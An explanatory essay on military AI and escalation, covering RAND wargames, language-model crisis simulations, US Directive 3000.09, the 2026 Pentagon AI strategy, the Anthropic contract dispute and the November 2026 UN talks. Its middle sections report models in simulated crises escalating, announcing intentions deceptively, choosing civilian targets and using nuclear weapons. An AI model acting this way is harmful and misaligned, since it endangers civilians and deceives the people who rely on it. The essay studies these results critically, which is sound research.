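Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND examined these dangers in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), using a wargame about conventional conflict involving forces with AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The systems' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended.

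A hypothetical example shows how the two findings could be connected. A commander sets patrol drones to return fire automatically and makes sure the enemy knows. The threat becomes more believable because the commander can no longer hesitate. But if a frightened enemy crew fires a warning shot, the drones return fire before the commander hears about it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A force might therefore delegate to frighten an opponent, even if it gained nothing from deciding sooner. Delegating for this reason is hard to do safely, because the threat is weaker if a commander can easily take back control.

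RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to stop. A warship that turns away may be giving up or moving to a better firing position. A captain can try to judge which it is from the ship's earlier behaviour and the politics of the crisis, but a machine might detect only a change of course. RAND called its study exploratory. A single wargame can show how escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

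### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models play the decision-makers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five models made decisions for imaginary nations. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models had similar results.

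The newest studies use different methods. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, counted how often models chose civilian targets. Payne had pairs of models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Jensen and colleagues from CSIS and Scale AI asked models separate multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a small wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue.

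| Study | Models | Amount of play | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 90 simulated crises | All three chose civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per crisis and Gemini 0.9 |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Each used tactical nuclear weapons in 64–86% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 American and Chinese models | About 380,000 answers | Nuclear threat or use in 8–23% of answers about escalation, depending on the model; use alone in under 2% |
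| League and Dawson | AI players, model not named | 3 versions of the game, a few runs each | Nuclear attacks only after Red received an explicit goal |

Drinkall's study bears most directly on lethal authority because it concerns the choice of targets. The models chose more harmful strikes as a crisis went on. Drinkall scored each strike for simulated civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test limited to the early turns would have missed this increase. These were ordinary commercial models, though, and newer ones have since replaced them.

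Payne's game comes closest to a flash war. On each turn, both models chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without being shown the other's choice. They also announced what they intended to do, and these announcements could be deceptive. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, though it had already chosen severe nuclear options in each case. Gemini started the third such war deliberately. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. In terms of the simple model above, k was usually at least 1.

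Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy, so 17 per cent is one game in six. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

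The deadline limited the number of turns, so a losing model had a reason to gamble before the last turn but had just as much time to think about each move. Its position was like that of a commander facing an imminent ceasefire, not one who has 12 seconds to stop a missile. Payne's result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of having to decide quickly.

### Why the results differ

Jensen and colleagues' figures are lower than Payne's partly because the two studies count differently. Jensen and colleagues asked about one decision at a time, whereas Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chooses a nuclear threat or strike with probability p on each turn, and the turns are independent, it does so at least once in 16 turns with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 74 per cent when p is 8 per cent and 98 per cent when p is 23 per cent. In Payne's games, models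 went at least as far as a nuclear signal in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, although his definition of a signal was broader.

The same calculation does not explain the nuclear strikes. A 2 per cent chance of a strike on each turn gives a 28 per cent chance of at least one over 16 turns, far below Payne's 64–86 per cent. The two studies used mostly different models. Payne's game may also have made nuclear use more attractive, for instance because an opponent kept escalating.

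Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which they believe contains far more reasoning about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that the rules of the games are responsible. Their AI players resolved the border dispute peacefully, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

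They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It initially set no goals, and it let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out which difference matters. If goals cause the escalation, a commander could reduce it by writing better orders, since an order to settle a dispute on Red's terms leaves out the losses Red is willing to accept. If the training text causes it, changing the orders may help much less.

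Other simulations have escalated less. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or coercive bargaining.

Jensen and colleagues also found that models often answered the same question inconsistently. They put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for a consistent recommendation. Opponents who knew which model the officer used would still struggle to predict its recommendation, which makes deterrence harder.

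The country that a model was advising mattered more than the nationality of its developer. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The developer's nationality did not explain the results, since two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, chose nuclear options most often and another, ERNIE, did so least often.

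### From language models to real commands

Most of these language-model games have the models act as a government deciding how far to escalate a war. Armed forces mainly want machines to find targets, draft plans and intercept missiles, and China and six other nuclear states say that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A flash war would be more likely to start among drones, radars and interceptors, most of which do not use language models to decide when to fire. RAND's game covered such forces, but it dates from 2020.

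The models also acted without a staff to review their proposals. In a real headquarters, officers might reject a model's proposal, or accept it because they were tired and the model had been right all week. None of the games tested which they would do. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear from their figures whether people would have made fewer nuclear threats. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and choices as human players, but those players were students.

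Running more games with the same model does not solve this problem. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Two nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a war, so researchers have no real case to check the results against. Models may also repeat history when they should respond to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this would be a poor guide to a crisis over Taiwan, which has no close precedent.

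An experiment closer to real command would give experienced officers a crisis, a model's advice and a time limit. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* provides part of the design. Its 2023 crisis games used players with at least ten years of national-security experience and randomly varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. Researchers could instead vary how long officers had to decide and whether the model could act without them. They could then separate the effects of time pressure from those of delegation, which none of the language-model games has done.

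## US weapons policy and the 2026 strategy that says speed wins

The United States has published rules that permit weapons that choose human targets by themselves, if senior officials approve them. China is not known to have issued an order permitting or forbidding such weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon and the White House began to revise the US rules and much of the related policy, often citing speed as the reason.

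### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

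The directive does not define "appropriate". The word could mean that an officer studies every target, or only that an officer decides when and where to switch a weapon on. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous wording from 2012. The directive contains no standard, though it arguably needs several, because one would hardly suit both a missile that arrives in 30 seconds and a building that has stood for 20 years.

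US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 directive, and it is also true of the 2023 text, which relies on senior review instead. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon is reviewed again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

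The reviewers must verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or prompt an operator for input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, that tests have covered realistic conditions and an enemy's countermeasures, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need".

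A weapon is semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, if an operator selects what it attacks. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but choosing a type, such as every tank of a certain model, is not enough. The table applies the rules to hypothetical systems.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks buildings for an officer to approve | Probably not a weapon system | No |
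| Drone that follows a tank its pilot has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| Drone that searches for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Autonomous; the exemption for local defence covers only equipment as targets | Yes |
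| Program that attacks enemy computers | Outside the directive | No |

The first row would cover most decision-support software, though the boundary is unclear. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out or rank targets, so software connected to a launcher might count as part of one. It would then have to pass the directive's tests, but it would not need the senior review as long as an operator selected the targets.

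CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a large gap, because the strike on the school in Minab passed through such software. But reviewers would also have to examine how long officers spend on each target, which depends on workload and can change after the review.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

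### Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026

The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The Department of War (2026) set out its new approach in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". His main orders are:

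- The chief digital and AI office must measure how fast seven leading projects deploy their software and how long their operational cycles take, and report monthly.
- Suppliers must make it possible to install the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
- The Pentagon's cost-assessment director must review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.
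- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include "any lawful use" terms, and the department must use models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

One of the seven projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Execution" might mean passing an approved target to a gun crew, as Maven already does, or approving the target. In June, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said the Pentagon's new network of agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

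The strategy does not itself grant machines lethal authority. Its public text does not mention Directive 3000.09 or change who may approve an attack, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. However, the directive has its own waiver procedure, and the board is not known to have tried to waive any of it. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and receives its monthly progress reports, and is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before its development. The under secretary therefore has to promote speed and also decide when to refuse approval.

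### Fast adoption and fast decisions

Hegseth calls "cycle time and adoption rates" decisive, as though they were much the same. Adoption speed is how soon troops receive a new tool. The Joint Chiefs' 2000 definition of decision superiority includes decision speed, which is how soon troops act on what they see, but not adoption speed.

Adopting software quickly is different from making decisions quickly. An army could install a new model every month and still give its officers two hours to examine each target, or it could keep the same air-defence software for 20 years and let it fire within seconds. Adopting a tool sooner may even slow a decision for good reason. If Maven's new function for flagging inconsistent intelligence had been available to Central Command in February, its staff might have stopped to look again at the school in Minab.

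Officials who promoted the strategy spoke mainly about adopting AI quickly. "In modern warfare, the fastest innovator will be the winner," Hegseth said in a speech quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said speed "defines victory in the AI era" and promised to match the AI industry's pace. Ukraine's rapid improvement of its drones supports their argument, but it does not follow that officers should spend less time on each attack.

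The strategy could still push them in that direction. If a project's managers have to report their operational cycle time every month, they have a reason to shorten every step in it, including a commander's review.

### Removing obstacles and removing checks

Slow purchasing has done harm, as with Central Command's old targeting database and the 82nd Airborne's unconnected systems. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article on defence purchasing, falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending. The article quotes Hegseth's aim "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

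The strategy also contains sensible engineering advice. Hegseth wants operators to report problems within days, and in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, close contact between soldiers and programmers did lead to better algorithms. He also wants open designs, so that the Pentagon can replace one component without the original contractor's help.

But Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers, next to contracting rules and limits on data sharing. He doesn't distinguish paperwork that delays a useful update from a test that would show the software mistakes timber lorries for missile launchers. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth does not define the word or estimate either risk.

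Suppose, with invented figures, that a force at war uses software that proposes 1,000 targets a month, 50 of them wrong. A new model is expected to cut the errors to 20, but testing it would take three months. If the force skips the tests and the model works, it avoids 90 errors over those three months. If the model has a hidden fault that causes 200 errors a month, and staff take a month to notice and switch back, the force makes 150 extra errors. Assuming the tests would have found the fault, skipping them reduces errors on average only if the chance of such a fault is below 37.5 per cent (90/240).

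If the staff need three months to notice the fault, the extra errors rise to 450 and the chance has to be below about 17 per cent (90/540). Hegseth's trade-off is therefore easier to defend when a force watches closely for mistakes. It is also easier to defend in war than in peace, because a three-month delay in peacetime causes no deaths unless a war begins during it.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by how quickly it adopts technology instead of by reliability or performance. This slightly overstates the problem, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But the strategy does not require anyone to count wrongly identified targets, and a project could report excellent figures for deployment, use and cycle time while such errors increased.

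The order on exercises may also make mistakes harder to find. An exercise without AI can show whether officers can still plan unaided, and the Army War College games lacked comparison teams without software. Hegseth ordered a review of the funding rather than automatic cuts, but an organiser who wants to protect a budget will probably give software to every team.

The 30-day target could conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires a new senior review of a weapon if its algorithms change substantially. The conflict is limited because most of the models will go into office and planning software, where no such rule applies. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later naval strategy accepts the same trade-off for language models and agents aboard warships. The Navy wants them to keep working when communications fail, but engineers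 ashore are least able to notice a fault then.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and a steering committee on the risks of advanced AI. Congress set these requirements by statute, so the board can't waive them, and it can't waive the laws of war either.

### New doctrine and an order to revise the directive

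In April the military approved a revised manual on how US forces choose what to attack. It makes the speed argument much more directly than the January strategy does. The manual is unclassified but not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it.

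The quoted passage repeats the premises about speed and rivals from the argument for delegation and reaches nearly the same conclusion. In 2016 Robert Work made an exception only for things that move faster than human reactions, but the passage has no such limit. Still, "may require" is a forecast and does not authorise anything. The manual also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

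A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Patriot and Aegis can fire automatically, so the statement is accurate only if "AI" excludes older systems like these.

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum says competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight, and it orders faster adoption. It also requires testing and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a standard that a person on the loop could meet.

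The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Annual review is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, though it also gives officials a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

Ten days after Trump signed, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a letter to Hegseth from Senator Gallego, who feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also argued that an accident could lead an allied government to close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing one.

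The Pentagon is also preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed equipment quickly and in large numbers. Pilots may still steer every drone, but if the command has too few of them, it would have the same reason as Ukraine to let software do more. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president can create the command under existing law, although some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

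### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The January order on contracts led to a conflict with Anthropic. The company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

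According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), the Pentagon wanted AI for "all lawful purposes" and denied that a private company could define those purposes, while Anthropic held that some uses were too harmful to enable for any contract.

The Pentagon has a good point about authority, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a commander can't consult several suppliers' terms in the middle of a battle. Anthropic's best argument is that legality is a low standard for a machine. US policy allows autonomous weapons that pass review, but a weapon can be lawful while the model inside it is unfit for the task, and the developer may know this before the buyer does. Because the directive that requires the review is policy, not law, an official could also waive the review without making the weapon unlawful. An "any lawful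 use" clause therefore doesn't guarantee the supplier that the review will happen.

The two sides may not have meant the same thing by "autonomous weapon." Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what the term means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. Even with an agreed definition, a ban on "fully autonomous" use would leave out much of what matters. When Central Command used Claude to propose targets in Iran, as Kane and Chaudhry describe, people formally approved the attacks, so Anthropic's limit would not have applied even if an officer had approved them without reviewing them.

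Since then, government policy has moved towards the Pentagon's position. Under the June memorandum, the government must ensure that no company can, without federal approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The White House text allows exceptions of up to a year.

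This addresses the danger of a supplier switching off its software during a war, but not the disagreement over permitted uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds that the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are permitted. The memorandum left the rules for autonomous weapons to the revision of Directive 3000.09.

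### The UN talks of November 2026

An international treaty could set the same limit for every country. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. The delegates agreed on 21 November, after a final session that ran past four in the morning, that government experts would develop an international instrument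 within two years. The experts may recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that a month earlier 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority can pass a resolution. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in the 1990s, but it would not bind a military power that refused to sign.

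The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and limits on the rest. Under those rules, a gun that fired by itself at people approaching a base would be illegal, but three officials could approve it under Directive 3000.09. Automatic defence against missiles could continue. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven or Lavender, because a person formally approves each target.

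The experts have until late 2028. By then the US Autonomous Warfare Command should have been operating for about a year, and Directive 3000.09 should have had two of its yearly reviews.
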